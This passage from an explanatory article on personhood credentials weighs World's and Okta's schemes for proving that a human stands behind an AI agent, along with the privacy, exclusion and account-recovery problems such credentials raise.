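World already sells the last kind. In its announcement on Business Wire, it promises "a provable record that a human was in the loop". It also says that the identity company Okta plans a product called Human Principal, which would let businesses check whether a person is behind an agent. Such a record would be good evidence if a customer later denied ordering a sofa, but it would be little evidence of supervision if an employee approved 300 actions a day with a quick tap on each.

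Adler and colleagues expect honest users to verify their agents voluntarily, which would make unverified agents look suspicious. This works only where verification brings some benefit, and a shopping agent on Amazon may get none. The credential also lets a marketplace suspend the person behind a harmful agent, but that person stays anonymous, so someone who lost money can't sue them.

### Privacy and exclusion

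A customer doesn't have to do anything for Emma's chat to carry a notice, but she has to prove something about herself to get a credential. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics and then dismiss what they write online as the work of bots. But 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity, and some of them might find a personhood credential easier to get than the checks that now shut them out.

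The cryptography protects people only if the issuer and the websites follow the design. An issuer may keep more data than it needs, and a dishonest website could falsely tell a user that she must upload her passport to renew the credential. Some governments have restricted World's data collection, though they later lifted some of those restrictions. In a related business, the digital identity company Yoti stopped offering its app in Spain in September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). An appeal could still bring the app back.

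People also lose their phones. *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business* (Salmon, 2026) lists account recovery and single-use codes meant to protect anonymity among World's new features. Recovery has to be easy enough that a lost phone doesn't shut someone out of her bank, but not so easy that one person can collect several credentials.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers of credentials, so that no single issuer can shut a person out completely, and suggest that websites require credentials only for extra features, not for basic service. Both precautions are sensible. A dating site or a public consultation may have good reason to ask for proof, because one person posing as hundreds does real damage there. A shop has no such reason to require an iris scan from a customer who wants to track a parcel.
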